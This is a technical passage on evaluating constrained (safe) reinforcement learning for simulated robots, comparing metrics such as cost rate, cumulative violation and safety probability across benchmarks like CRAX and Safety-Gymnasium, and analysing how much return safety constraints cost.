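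The Ant's speed-limited task is the closest match between CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, since it needs only a standard robot and a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues set CRAX's episode length to 1,000 steps, turned off its reward scaling, and trained PPO-Lagrangian in both suites for 2 million steps, with ten runs in each. Both versions reached a return of about 3,000, with a cost that oscillated around 25. But the return levelled off after about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and CRAX's policies exceeded the cost budget by less during training. The simulators handle contact with the ground differently, and the two PPO implementations differ in network size and in how they keep actions within range. A researcher who compared learning speed or violations during training across the suites could mistake the effects of these differences for an effect of the safety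 method.

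## How constrained methods are compared

A comparison of constrained methods needs at least two numbers, return and cost, and often a third for the harm done during training. Researchers combine these numbers in different ways, and the choice can change which method ranks first.

### Return, cost and cost rate

Ray and colleagues measure three quantities in each training run. Two are the average return per episode, J, and the average cost per episode, C. The third is the cost rate:

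ρ = total cost over all of training / total number of training steps

J and C, measured at the end of training, describe the final policy, while the cost rate ρ covers all of training. With T steps per episode, the average training episode stays within the budget d if ρT ≤ d. For a budget of 25 and 1,000-step episodes, the cost rate should therefore be at most 0.025. The half-cheetah in the earlier example speeds throughout the first 200 of its 1,000 episodes, so its cost rate is at least 0.2, eight times the limit.

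A cost rate makes runs of different lengths easier to compare, but Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run can make early harm look smaller. If that half-cheetah trained for 10,000 episodes instead of 1,000 and never sped in the extra 9,000, its cost rate would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, although its total cost would be the same.

Returns also have different scales on different tasks. To average over tasks, Ray and colleagues divide each result by that of unconstrained PPO:

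normalised return = J / J_PPO
normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / max(10⁻⁶, C_PPO − d)
normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ_PPO

Suppose PPO has a return of 20 and a cost of 125, and a constrained method has a return of 8 and a cost of 35. The method's normalised return is 8/20, or 0.4. With a cost budget of 25, the method exceeds the budget by 10 and PPO exceeds it by 100, so the method's normalised violation is 10/100, or 0.1. The violation is never negative, so staying far under budget on one task can't offset exceeding it on another.

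This scale depends on how unsafe PPO is. If PPO's cost were 35, the same overrun of 10 would give a violation of 1 instead of 0.1. When PPO stays within budget, as it does on the easiest level of CRAX's Pathway and Height, the denominator is 10⁻⁶, so an overrun of 1 would give a violation of a million. The formula is therefore useful only where PPO clearly breaks the constraint.

### Ranking methods near the budget

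Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that meets it. If two agents meet the budget after equal training, the better one has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, neither ranks above the other. For averages over many tasks, Ray and colleagues also accept a violation that is "within noise of zero".

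An allowance for noise matters because a Lagrange multiplier pushes the cost towards the budget, so a method that works well can easily finish slightly above it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) studies how to learn a constraint from comparisons between pairs of episodes, and uses PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs as the standard to match. On a navigation task with a budget of 20, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 23.5 and a cost of 20.7, while a competing method, RLSF, had a return of 5.8 and a cost of 8.2. Without an allowance for noise, RLSF ranks higher because it stayed within the budget, even though PPO-Lagrangian's overrun of 0.7 was smaller than the reported uncertainty of 1.9 in its cost.

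CRAX makes no such allowance. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25. In each of the 24 cases (eight tasks at three levels), the safe method with the highest return wins. The last two columns of the table below are a recount from their detailed results that treats costs of up to 28 as safe.

| Method | Wins | Within budget | Wins, limit of 28 | Within limit of 28 |
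|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 7 | 92% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 6 | 96% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 | 88% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 1 | 100% |
| PPO, no constraint | 2 | 12% | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 1 | 79% | 1 | 100% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| PPO with Sauté RL | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |

PPO-Lagrangian stays within budget in the largest share of cases, but P3O has far more wins, even though it exceeds the budget in seven cases.

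The share within budget doesn't account for return, so it favours overly cautious policies. On the easiest speed-limited humanoid task, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian both count as safe, but FOCOPS, with a cost of only 3, had a return of 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. The number of wins doesn't account for the margin of victory. P3O's win on the easiest Pathway task, by 9,137 to 9,095, counts the same as FOCOPS's win on the easiest Push task, where it returned 64.3 and the next safe method 26.6. P3O also gets a win for the hardest Lift task, where its return was 0.1.

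The recount is sensitive to small overruns. P3O's seven failures had costs between 25.2 and 29.0, all close to the limit. FOCOPS had the highest return on the easiest Goal task, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was over the limit, so PPO-Lagrangian won with 34.3. Raising the limit to 28 changes the winner in four cases and puts CRPO within two wins of P3O.

A difference of 0.1 in cost may well be noise. Tomilin and colleagues use 128 test episodes and ten training runs. Policy B from the earlier example, whose cost is 0 in 95% of episodes and 500 in the rest, would still have a standard error of about 3 after 1,280 episodes. The error would be smaller if costs varied less between episodes, but a strict limit will still accept some policies and reject others when the data are too noisy to show a difference between them.

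### Speed of learning and harm along the way

Two methods can finish with the same return and cost after very different training. Tomilin and colleagues therefore calculate two further measures from the training curves, where R(t) and C(t) are the average return and cost per episode after t steps of a run of length T:

reward efficiency = (1 / (R* × T)) ∫ R(t) dt
cumulative violation = (1 / (d × T)) ∫ max(0, C(t) − d) dt

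R* is the highest final return among the constrained methods on that task. If a method's return rises steadily from zero to R* over the whole run, its reward efficiency is 0.5. If it reaches R* in the first quarter and stays there, its efficiency is about 0.88. Because R* depends on which methods are compared, adding a method with a higher final return would lower the other methods' scores. Reward efficiency also doesn't measure safety.

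The cumulative violation is the average cost overrun as a fraction of the budget. A value of 1 means that the average overrun equals the budget.

The paper reports both measures for four methods on the easiest level of each task. P3O had the highest average reward efficiency, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the PID version. It also violated the constraint most, with the highest cumulative violation on five of the eight tasks. The exceptions were Circle, and Height and Pathway, where none of the four methods ever exceeded the budget. On the speed-limited humanoid, P3O's average overrun was more than 25 per episode. A run there has 500 million steps, or 250,000 full-length episodes, so the total excess cost was over 6 million. This excess can't be inferred from P3O's final cost on that task, which was 19.3.

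The PID multiplier violated the budget less than the ordinary multiplier on every task where either exceeded it, which supports its designers' claim that it reduces overshoot. This advantage doesn't appear in CRAX's table of wins, where the PID version has one win and P3O has eight.

Cost rate and cumulative violation can also rank runs differently by harm during training. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget is 25. Run 1 has a cost of 25 in every episode, while run 2 has a cost of 5 in 90% of its episodes and 105 in the other 10%, which are consecutive.

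| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Better run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.015 | Run 2 |
| Cumulative violation | 0 | 0.32 | Run 1 |

Ray and colleagues defend counting all cost, including cost within the budget, because equal totals usually mean equal risk. They concede that a run with large swings in cost can be less desirable than a steady run with the same cost rate. Cumulative violation detects those swings, but it counts any cost within the budget as zero.

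### Cost saved for each unit of return lost

Some comparisons have no budget. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, train policies from human demonstrations without showing them the costs. They score each method against unconstrained soft actor-critic (SAC):

ratio = percentage reduction in cost / percentage reduction in return

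A second, cautious version of the calculation first adds one standard deviation to each average cost and subtracts one standard deviation from each average return. The two versions give different results on a task in which a car robot presses buttons. SAC had a return of 19.5 and a cost of 299 on this task.

| Method | Return | Cost | Ratio | Cautious ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL, the paper's own method | −3.8 | 70 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
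| SAC-GAIL, which imitates the demonstrations | 0.1 | 98 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros rank SafeQIL first because they consider it more reliable in bad runs. Their ranking depends on standard deviations that are very uncertain, since each method had only three training runs. Both policies would also exceed a budget of 25, and neither performs the task well.

More seriously, the ratio can rank a small improvement above a large one. Cutting cost by 1% for a 0.1% loss of return gives a ratio of 10, while eliminating all cost for a 50% loss of return gives only 2. This affected the results on a pushing task, where one version of ICRL, a method that infers constraints from demonstrations, had a higher ratio than SafeQIL (1.16 versus 0.54) despite its higher cost (179 versus 57).

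The ratio also fails when a method improves on the baseline in both return and cost. On the same pushing task, the human demonstrator had a return of 7.46 and a cost of zero, while SAC had a return of 1.50 and a cost of 245. The demonstrator reduced cost by 100% and increased return by 397%, so its ratio is −0.25, which is worse than that of any learned policy.

### How many runs, and with which settings

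A training run's random seed determines the network's initial weights and the random choices made during training. To find out how many seeds a comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues ran every method 20 times on each of the eight easiest tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final scores. Averaged over tasks, methods, return and cost, the interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and further seeds narrowed it less. With three seeds, a mean score of 100 would therefore have an interval of about 60 to 140.

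Results from only a few seeds can look more certain than they are. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the early runs happened to agree. The number of seeds needed also depends on the task. With ten seeds, the interval was around 5% on Goal and Circle but around 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway. P3O's winning margin of 0.5% on Pathway is therefore very weak evidence that it performs better. Safety Gym's baselines and the SafeQIL comparison both used three seeds.

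More seeds don't fix a comparison in which some methods have unsuitable settings. CRAX took its shared settings from software tuned for unconstrained running, including a PPO clip of 0.3, which limits changes to action probabilities. Tomilin and colleagues lowered the clip to 0.1 on the easiest Push task, using three seeds and 300 million steps, and the table shows the results.

| Method | Return, clip 0.3 | Cost, clip 0.3 | Return, clip 0.1 | Cost, clip 0.1 |
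|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 24.6 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 31.4 | 25.2 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 25.3 | 82.1 | 25.9 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 | 24.2 | Not used | Not used |

FOCOPS, the previous leader, has no clip. Its best return within budget in any of the paper's tests on this task was 71.2, achieved with one of its own settings changed and 500 million training steps. The other three methods all exceed 71.2 with the lower clip. PPO-Lagrangian would rank first under CRAX's strict rule because the other two are slightly over budget.

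Changing the clip setting, which is unrelated to safety, more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's return. Changing the safety-specific settings of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, P3O or FOCOPS altered return by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Their costs usually stayed near the budget whatever the settings, although P3O was less consistent. CRAX's conclusions about which methods are safe therefore depend less on the choice of settings than its ranking by return does.

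Sauté RL was an exception. On Goal, it had a return of 36.9 and a cost of 99.8 with one value of the discount that governs its remaining budget, and a return of −0.6 and a cost of 0.2 with another. Benchmark results from a single value could therefore make the method look either unsafe or ineffective.

### How the budget affects the comparison

Li and colleagues set the budget by task: 5 for each of three speed-limited runners, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They argue that a uniform budget would be too loose to matter on simple tasks and too tight to meet on hard ones. To test this, they repeated the experiment with a budget of 20 for every task. PbCRL is their own method, and PPO-BT is a simpler way to learn the constraint from comparisons.

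| Method | Push: return, budget 35 | Push: return, budget 20 | Button: return, budget 40 | Button: return, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, true costs | 4.77 | 1.81 | 8.96 | 2.62 |
| PbCRL | 3.20 | 1.77 | 8.73 | 1.78 |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 | 1.90 | 9.01 | 1.97 |
| RLSF | 1.07 | 0.73 | −2.01 | −2.73 |

Under the uniform budget, PPO-Lagrangian kept 38% of its return on Push and 29% on Button, so the paper somewhat overstates the result when it describes returns as near zero and the methods as indistinguishable. The differences between methods did shrink. On Push, the top three ended within 0.13 of one another, although PPO-BT's cost of 28 still distinguished it.

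On the runners, raising the budget from 5 to 20 increased PPO-Lagrangian's return by only 1% to 7%. A budget of 20 is therefore demanding on one kind of task and makes little difference on another, even though it permits the same number of unsafe steps. This difference is a good reason to vary the budget between tasks to tell methods apart, but not when the budget represents a real safety requirement, because a harder task doesn't make more collisions acceptable. Researchers who choose budgets after seeing results could also favour their own method, so testing each method at several budgets would be more informative.

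### Final safety, training harm or clean episodes

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to positive cost budgets in safety-critical tasks. They argue that if any cost represents a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person, no amount is acceptable. In their view, a positive budget also confuses the definition of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. They accept budgets for softer limits, such as battery use or wear.

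Two measures follow from this position. A *safety probability* is the share of episodes with no cost, P(C = 0), where C is now the cost of one episode. A *safe reward* gives credit for return only in those clean episodes, and its value depends on how the unsafe ones are counted. Suppose a policy has one clean episode in 100, with a return of 300. Averaging over only the clean episodes gives 300, which looks excellent, while averaging over all 100 with each unsafe episode counted as zero gives 3. But if returns can be negative, counting an unsafe episode as zero may reward the violation.

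Like the chance constraints described earlier, the safety probability ignores severity, so touching a vase once counts the same as crashing at every step.

Wagner and colleagues judge only the finished policy, assuming that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting. Ray and colleagues count the harm from all of training. They note that algorithms without a memory of past experience have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them, which limits how low their cost rate can go. For methods with a pretrained safety critic, a fair count would include any real violations in the pretraining data.

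These positions concern different uses, so they conflict less than they seem to. Comparing final cost with a budget suits a policy trained in simulation whose violations cause gradual harm, such as motor wear. If a physical robot has to learn by trial and error, harm during training also matters, and total cost may be more useful than the cost rate when a single machine has to survive the training. Safety probability suits tasks where even one violation is unacceptable. It has to be calculated from individual episodes because average cost doesn't determine it. For example, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost of 24.9 on CRAX's easiest Goal task could occur with no violation-free episodes or with more than 97% of episodes violation-free.

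## How much return is lost to satisfying constraints

The return lost to a constraint is the gap between the best unconstrained return and the best safe return, plus the gap between the best safe return and the return the method achieves. Benchmarks usually give only a rough total of the two, because nobody knows the best safe return. A few tasks have dynamics simple enough to calculate it.

### A task where the loss can be split

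Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH, their learned filter, on a double integrator, which behaves like a cart on a straight track. The policy sets the cart's acceleration between −1 and 1, and any position outside −1 to 1 violates the constraint. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the nearer of two targets, at −2 and 2, which both lie one unit outside the safe region.

Without the constraint, the cart would stop at a target and receive a reward of 0 per step from then on. The constraint keeps it from reaching a target, so it does best by stopping at the limit, where the reward is −1 per step. Once the cart has settled, the constraint therefore lowers the best possible reward by 1 per step, whatever the algorithm.

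Zhang and colleagues could also work out the best safe controller from the cart's maximum braking, which makes the shortfall a simple subtraction:

| Controller | Return | Safe episodes | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, calculated | −219.37 | 100% | 0 |
| Policy trained through an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% | 0.03 |
| FAITH | −220.64 | 100% | 1.27 |
| FAITH, policy trained without the filter | −230.45 | 97.5% | 11.08 |
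| Policy trained through a simplified filter, gain 0.5 | −241.39 | 99.95% | 22.02 |
| Policy trained through a simplified filter, gain 3 | −187.46 | 0% | −31.91 |

FAITH's shortfall in return over a whole episode is only slightly larger than the return lost to the constraint in a single step once the system has settled. The constraint therefore accounts for almost all of the loss, and a better algorithm could recover hardly any of it.

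The simplified filters leave out the limit on acceleration. They cap the cart's speed towards the boundary at the remaining distance multiplied by a fixed gain. At position 0.5, a gain of 0.5 allows a speed of only 0.25, although the cart could brake in time from a speed of 1. This caution lowers the return by 22. A gain of 3 allows a speed of 1.5 at the same position. The cart needs a distance of 1.125 to stop from that speed, so it overshoots. The return with this gain is higher than the best safe return only because the cart breaks the constraint in every episode.

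### The 2019 baselines

Most tasks have no such calculation. Ray and colleagues reported their Safety Gym results as a share of unconstrained PPO's. The table shows averages over the 18 constrained tasks and the returns for each robot. TRPO-Lagrangian combines trust region policy optimization with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Method | Return, all tasks | Violation, all tasks | Return, Point | Return, Car | Return, Doggo |
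|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 144% | 116% | 69% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 35% | 37% | 0% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 57% | 37% | 5% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 78% | 59% | 101% | 79% | 55% |

The multiplier methods nearly eliminated the violations but lost two thirds to three quarters of the return. Constrained policy optimization kept 78% of the return but went far over budget, so that figure isn't the return of a safe policy. Denser hazards increased the loss of return. PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% of PPO's return on level 1 and 13% on level 2.

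These figures don't show how much of the loss was avoidable. Nobody calculated the best safe return for these tasks, so a method that kept 24% could have been close to the optimum or far below it. PPO also isn't the best unconstrained policy, since TRPO had a 44% higher return with the Point robot. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warned that each algorithm might be able to do better.

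The Doggo results suggest a large shortfall. Doggo faces the same kinds of goals and hazards as Point and learned to walk with PPO, but it earned no return with PPO-Lagrangian. The hazards alone seem unlikely to explain this, since Point kept a third of its return. Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained algorithms had trouble learning to walk safely.

### What newer methods keep

The table shows more recent results from CRAX. It divides the returns reported by Tomilin and colleagues by the return of unconstrained PPO on the same task and level. "Best safe" is the highest return among the other methods with a cost below 25.

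| Task | Best safe: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | PPO-Lagrangian: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 94% | 244% | 218% | 94% | 56% | 27% |
| Circle | 90% | 69% | 45% | 71% | 51% | 42% |
| Push | 100% | 74% | 82% | 41% | 20% | 12% |
| Velocity, humanoid | 45% | 30% | 35% | 45% | 27% | 33% |
| Height, humanoid | 93% | 65% | 71% | 53% | 48% | 51% |
| Pathway, two-legged walker | 111% | 72% | 39% | 109% | 65% | 19% |
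| Lift, six-legged robot | 99% | 80% | 1% | 92% | 29% | 0% |
| Reach, robot arm | 86% | 92% | 61% | 49% | 33% | 9% |

On level 1, the best safe method kept at least 90% of PPO's return on all three navigation tasks, but only 45% on the speed-limited humanoid. The share kept on other walking tasks varies widely. In FAITH, the humanoid kept 97% of the unfiltered return when walking near a protected region and 65% when pushed.

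PPO-Lagrangian fell short of the best safe return by at least the gap between the two halves of the table, because the best safe return is at least as high as any safe policy's return. On level 1 of Push, FOCOPS's return was 37.7 higher than PPO-Lagrangian's, so PPO-Lagrangian fell short by at least that much, which is nearly all the return it lost relative to PPO.

PPO is an unreliable reference here too. On levels 2 and 3 of Goal, the best safe methods had more than twice its return, so PPO was far from the best unconstrained policy. On the humanoid running task, PPO ignores the speed limit and should do about equally well at every level, but its returns were 5,376, 5,966 and 2,583. Its cost was also lowest at the strictest limit, so some of its level 3 runs probably failed to learn to run. The best safe method at level 3 kept 35% of PPO's return at that level, but only 15% of PPO's level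 2 return. Some rewards also include a bonus for staying upright, which a robot can earn without moving, so these percentages can overstate how well a cautious policy performs the task.

### Whether reward and danger lie in the same place

A constraint reduces return only slightly when the robot can earn nearly the same reward somewhere safer. Tomilin and colleagues plot the paths of two policies through one episode of Goal level 1. PPO drives straight through the hazards and reaches 33 goals, while CRPO steers around most of the hazards and reaches 31.

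Circle has no such detour. In the plotted level 3 episode, PPO stays outside the boundary throughout, while CRPO follows a tighter loop inside it, where the robot is further from the target radius and so receives less reward per step. As the permitted area shrinks from level 1 to level 3, PPO's return stays at about 127, but CRPO's falls from 114.5 to 88.4 and then 67.4. The higher levels also add hazards inside the area, so some of the fall may be because the task is harder to learn.

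Speed limits reduce return the most, because the reward is largely the speed itself. A half-cheetah running at half speed can't make up the lost reward in another way.

### How tight the budget is

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The algorithm adapted its cost to each budget, but return fell substantially more when the budget was tightened from 25 to 15 than it rose when the budget was loosened from 25 to 35.

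Part of this unevenness follows from the constraint being an average. Let S(d) be the best safe return with a budget of d. If a designer runs the best policy for a budget of 15 in half of the episodes, chosen at random, and the best policy for 35 in the other half, the average cost is at most 25. The best policy for a budget of 25 must do at least as well as this mixture:

S(25) ≥ ½S(15) + ½S(35)

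and therefore

S(25) − S(15) ≥ S(35) − S(25)

So tightening the budget must lower the best policy's return by at least as much as loosening it by the same amount would raise it. The size of the difference depends on the task. For the half-cheetah, each speeding step adds the same amount of return, about 3.21, so changing the budget by 10 in either direction would change the return by about 32, or 1%. In a navigation task, the first few units of budget may allow the most valuable shortcuts, and later units may allow less useful ones. The inequality applies only to the best policies. A tight budget can also make learning harder, and the sweep doesn't separate the return lost that way from the larger loss to the best policy.

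The return lost also depends on the cost of each unsafe step. PPO's cost on level 3 of Circle was 99.4 over 1,000 steps. If the robot was outside the safe region for nearly every step, as in the plotted episode, each step outside costs about 0.1, and a budget of 25 lets the robot spend about a quarter of the episode there.

### When the budget is zero

When the cost budget is zero, a Lagrange multiplier can never fall, because the cost is never below the budget. Wagner and colleagues point out that a multiplier method then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value, and that a penalty that grows too large cannot shrink again.

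A two-step task illustrates a different problem with constrained policy optimization (CPO). The agent first decides whether to enter a second state, where one action earns a reward and the other risks a violation. The best safe policy always enters and takes the rewarding action. An untrained policy sometimes takes the risky action, which puts it over the limit on violations. CPO then uses each update to reduce violations as fast as possible. Entering less often reduces violations, so no update makes entering more likely. If the untrained policy enters 20% of the time, its return can never exceed 20% of the best safe return.

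Their method, SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation), demands only part of the available cost reduction. Let C_now be the current policy's cost and C_min the lowest cost that one update can reach without changing the policy too much. The update then solves:

maximise J(π)
subject to C(π) ≤ C_now − β(C_now − C_min)

The same limit on the size of the change applies. The *safety bias* β is 0.75 in the main experiments. The method behaves like CPO when β is 1, while a smaller β leaves the policy some freedom to raise its return. In the two-step task, it can use that freedom to learn the right action in the second state instead of avoiding that state.

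The algorithm calculates one step that raises reward as fast as possible and another that lowers cost as fast as possible, then blends them. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With β at 0.75, the blend has to lower the cost by 1.5. Weights of 1/6 on the reward step and 5/6 on the cost step do this, since 1/6 × 1 − 5/6 × 2 = −1.5.

For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that the exact update converges to the lowest possible cost and, if β is below 1, to the best return available at that cost. They prove only local improvement for the blended step.

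They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five runs of 20 million steps each. The other methods had a cost limit of zero. The table shows three of the tasks. The safe reward counts every episode with a violation as zero.

| Method | Car Circle: safe reward | Clean episodes | Point Goal: safe reward | Clean episodes | Swimmer: safe reward | Clean episodes |
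|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 1.6 | 68% | 48 | 98% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | −1.3 | 86% | −3.8 | 99% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 | 81% | 0.09 | 79% | 1.3 | 33% |
| FOCOPS | 8.1 | 96% | 2.2 | 34% | 15 | 88% |
| P3O | 7.1 | 94% | −0.02 | 64% | 94 | 88% |

CPO was about as safe as SB-TRPO on Car Circle and Swimmer but earned almost no reward. In recorded episodes, its car moved back and forth near the middle of the circle, and its swimmer sometimes stayed in place or went backwards. Most of this loss was avoidable, since SB-TRPO earned much more at a similar level of safety. But on Point Goal, SB-TRPO still broke the constraint in about a third of episodes, so its return there is not that of a safe policy.

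SB-TRPO's main version has no critics and estimates how good each action was from the recorded rewards and costs. Adding reward and cost critics raised the time per update from 0.26 to 8.1 seconds. With β unchanged, the critics raised the safe reward on Point Goal from 1.6 to 5.0 but lowered the share of clean episodes from 68% to 51%. Raising β to 0.8 returned both figures to about their levels without critics. On this task, the critics changed the balance between reward and safety more than they improved it.

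Wagner and colleagues also gave four of the other methods a cost limit of 15. They conclude that on the easier tasks this made the policies less safe without improving reward much. Their Car Circle results don't fully support this. CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3, although its share of clean episodes fell to 54%. The safe reward of C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, rose from 0.54 to 11, with 69% of episodes clean. Those clean episodes had an average return of about 16 (11 divided by 0.69), twice the 7.6 average for SB-TRPO's clean episodes. The car can apparently earn much more inside the boundary than SB-TRPO learned to, though some of the clean episodes may have had easier starting positions.

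On Swimmer, almost every episode had a safety violation under the looser limit, which a limit on average cost permits. The experiments don't include an unconstrained agent, so we can't calculate what share of the unconstrained return each method kept.

### Budget left unused

A policy whose cost is well under the budget may have given up return unnecessarily. On level 2 of CRAX's Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 7.3 and a return of 16.7. FOCOPS used nearly the whole budget, with a cost of 24.6, and had a return of 73.3.

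Even without a better method for comparison, mixing two policies can put a lower limit on the avoidable loss. On level 3 of Pathway, the best safe method was PPO with a fixed penalty, which had a return of 4,303 and a cost of 8.9. Unconstrained PPO had a return of 11,025 and a cost of 36.7. Suppose the designer runs the unconstrained policy in 58% of episodes, chosen at random, and the penalised one in the rest:

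average cost = 0.58 × 36.7 + 0.42 × 8.9 ≈ 25
average return = 0.58 × 11,025 + 0.42 × 4,303 ≈ 8,200

The best achievable safe return is therefore at least 8,200, or 74% of PPO's, compared with the 39% in the table. The best safe method lost 6,700 relative to PPO, and at least 3,900 of that was due to the method rather than the constraint. Such a mixture is acceptable only if the constraint applies to an average.

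The same calculation recovers almost no return on level 1 of the humanoid running task. PPO's cost there was 1,153, so a designer who otherwise used PPO-Lagrangian could run PPO in only about 1% of episodes, which would add 33 to a return of 2,443. Satisfying the constraint could account for most of the return lost on that task, but the results don't prove it.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes how a safety incentive can cause this kind of caution. In its example, a robot has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond, and the shortest route risks a fall into the water. If the reward for avoiding risk is too large, the robot stays away from the water and never reaches the rock.

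Their method still rewards a policy for being under budget, so that it turns back before it reaches the limit, but the reward levels off. If x is the cost minus the budget, the penalty is:

x if x ≥ 0
α(exp(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

With α at 1, the incentive to reduce cost further falls to 37% of its full strength when the policy's cost is 1 below the budget, and to less than 1% when it is 5 below. A penalty with a constant slope below the budget would keep pushing the cost down. By design, the policy still leaves some of the budget unused. If x is the cost minus the budget, η is the penalty's weight, and one more unit of budget would add λ to the return, the policy settles where η exp(x/α) = λ, which leaves α ln(η/λ) of the budget unused. With η at twice λ and α at 1, this is about 0.7.

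### When better exploration recovers the loss

A constrained learner can also fail to discover good safe behaviour. Tomilin and colleagues tested two remedies on four of CRAX's level 3 tasks. In *curriculum learning*, a method trains on levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn, with a third of the steps on each. In *transfer*, PPO trains on level 3 without a constraint for the first half of the steps, and a constrained method then continues from PPO's network for the second half.

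| Task at level 3 | Curriculum | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reach | Better for every method except PPO with a PID multiplier | Over budget for every method except FOCOPS |
| Pathway | Better | Better |
| Height | Better | No improvement |

Neither remedy changes the final task, its constraint or the total number of training steps. If a method reaches a higher return with either remedy and stays within budget, the difference must have been avoidable loss. On Pathway, direct training produced overcautious policies that left budget unused, and the policies that started from PPO used more of it. This agrees with the mixing calculation, which also gave a large avoidable loss on that task.

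The failures are less informative. On Goal, the lost return might be unavoidable, or both remedies might be poor ways to explore. Starting from an unsafe policy can also be a handicap. On Reach, most methods didn't unlearn PPO's unsafe behaviour in the time available.

Changing the base algorithm can also help. On level 1 of Height, PPO stays within budget even without a constraint. Soft actor-critic with a multiplier had a return of 4,988 there, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian, so most of the return that PPO-Lagrangian lost relative to PPO was avoidable.

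Learning from camera images also lowers return. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and three constrained methods on level 1 of Goal, Push and Circle, using images instead of the usual sensor readings. Every method earned less return with a camera on the robot, and less still with a camera outside it. With the outside camera, none of them learned to push the block. The constrained methods also had more trouble staying within budget. Since unconstrained PPO lost return too, part of the loss comes from learning from images and would remain without the constraint. Comparing each constrained method with PPO trained on the same images would fairly measure the return lost to safety.

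### Does safety have to cost return?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that with their filter, safety and return "do not compete". Tomilin and colleagues write in their introduction that satisfying safety constraints "necessitates sacrificing some reward". The two statements rely on different comparisons, so they need not conflict.

FAITH trains its policy on a reward with no safety term, and the theorem behind it concerns only the shortfall, but neither fact means that the constraint can be satisfied without losing return. The FAITH paper says that safety and performance "conflict" in the double integrator, where the cart loses 1 per step for as long as it waits at the limit.

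Tomilin and colleagues compare constrained policies with unconstrained ones, so their statement is about how much return is lost to the constraint. It is too strong as a general rule, because no return is lost whenever a best unconstrained policy is already safe. Their own results also include a case with no measured loss. On level 2 of Goal, FOCOPS stayed within budget and had more than twice PPO's return. This was possible only because PPO was far from the best unconstrained policy.

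The evidence supports a narrower version of each claim. Satisfying the constraint necessarily reduces return when earning more reward requires exceeding the limit, as it does for the cart and the speed-limited robots. When there is a safe way to earn the same reward, the loss can be small, and a large loss is more likely to come from the method. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only a constrained return and PPO's return. Adding each policy's constraint cost and the best safe return achieved by any method would at least put an upper limit on how much of the measured loss the constraint can explain.

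## How far a learned safety network can be trusted

A network that predicts danger has to learn from examples of danger, which a safe method tries to avoid. The better the method works, the fewer of these examples it collects. The network's errors are likely to be largest where it has the least training data, including in dangerous states the robot has never entered.

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), a simulated two-legged robot called Walker fails if its torso rises above a height of 1.2 or sinks below 0.8. Once the robot is in the air, no action can stop it from rising too far. A safety network therefore has to detect a bad take-off while the torso is still within these limits, and it can't learn this without examples of high jumps.

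### Where the examples come from

A simulator is the most convenient source of training data, because a simulated robot can fall any number of times without damage. The humanoid filter described earlier was trained in simulation. But the real robot may move differently from the simulated one. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), argues that this gap makes safety measures necessary after training as well as during it.

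*RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first trains a "guide" policy on recorded data from robot hands. A second policy then learns online, and for part of each episode the algorithm chooses between the two policies' actions. It tracks the remaining cost budget and uses a learned estimate of the cost still to come after each action.

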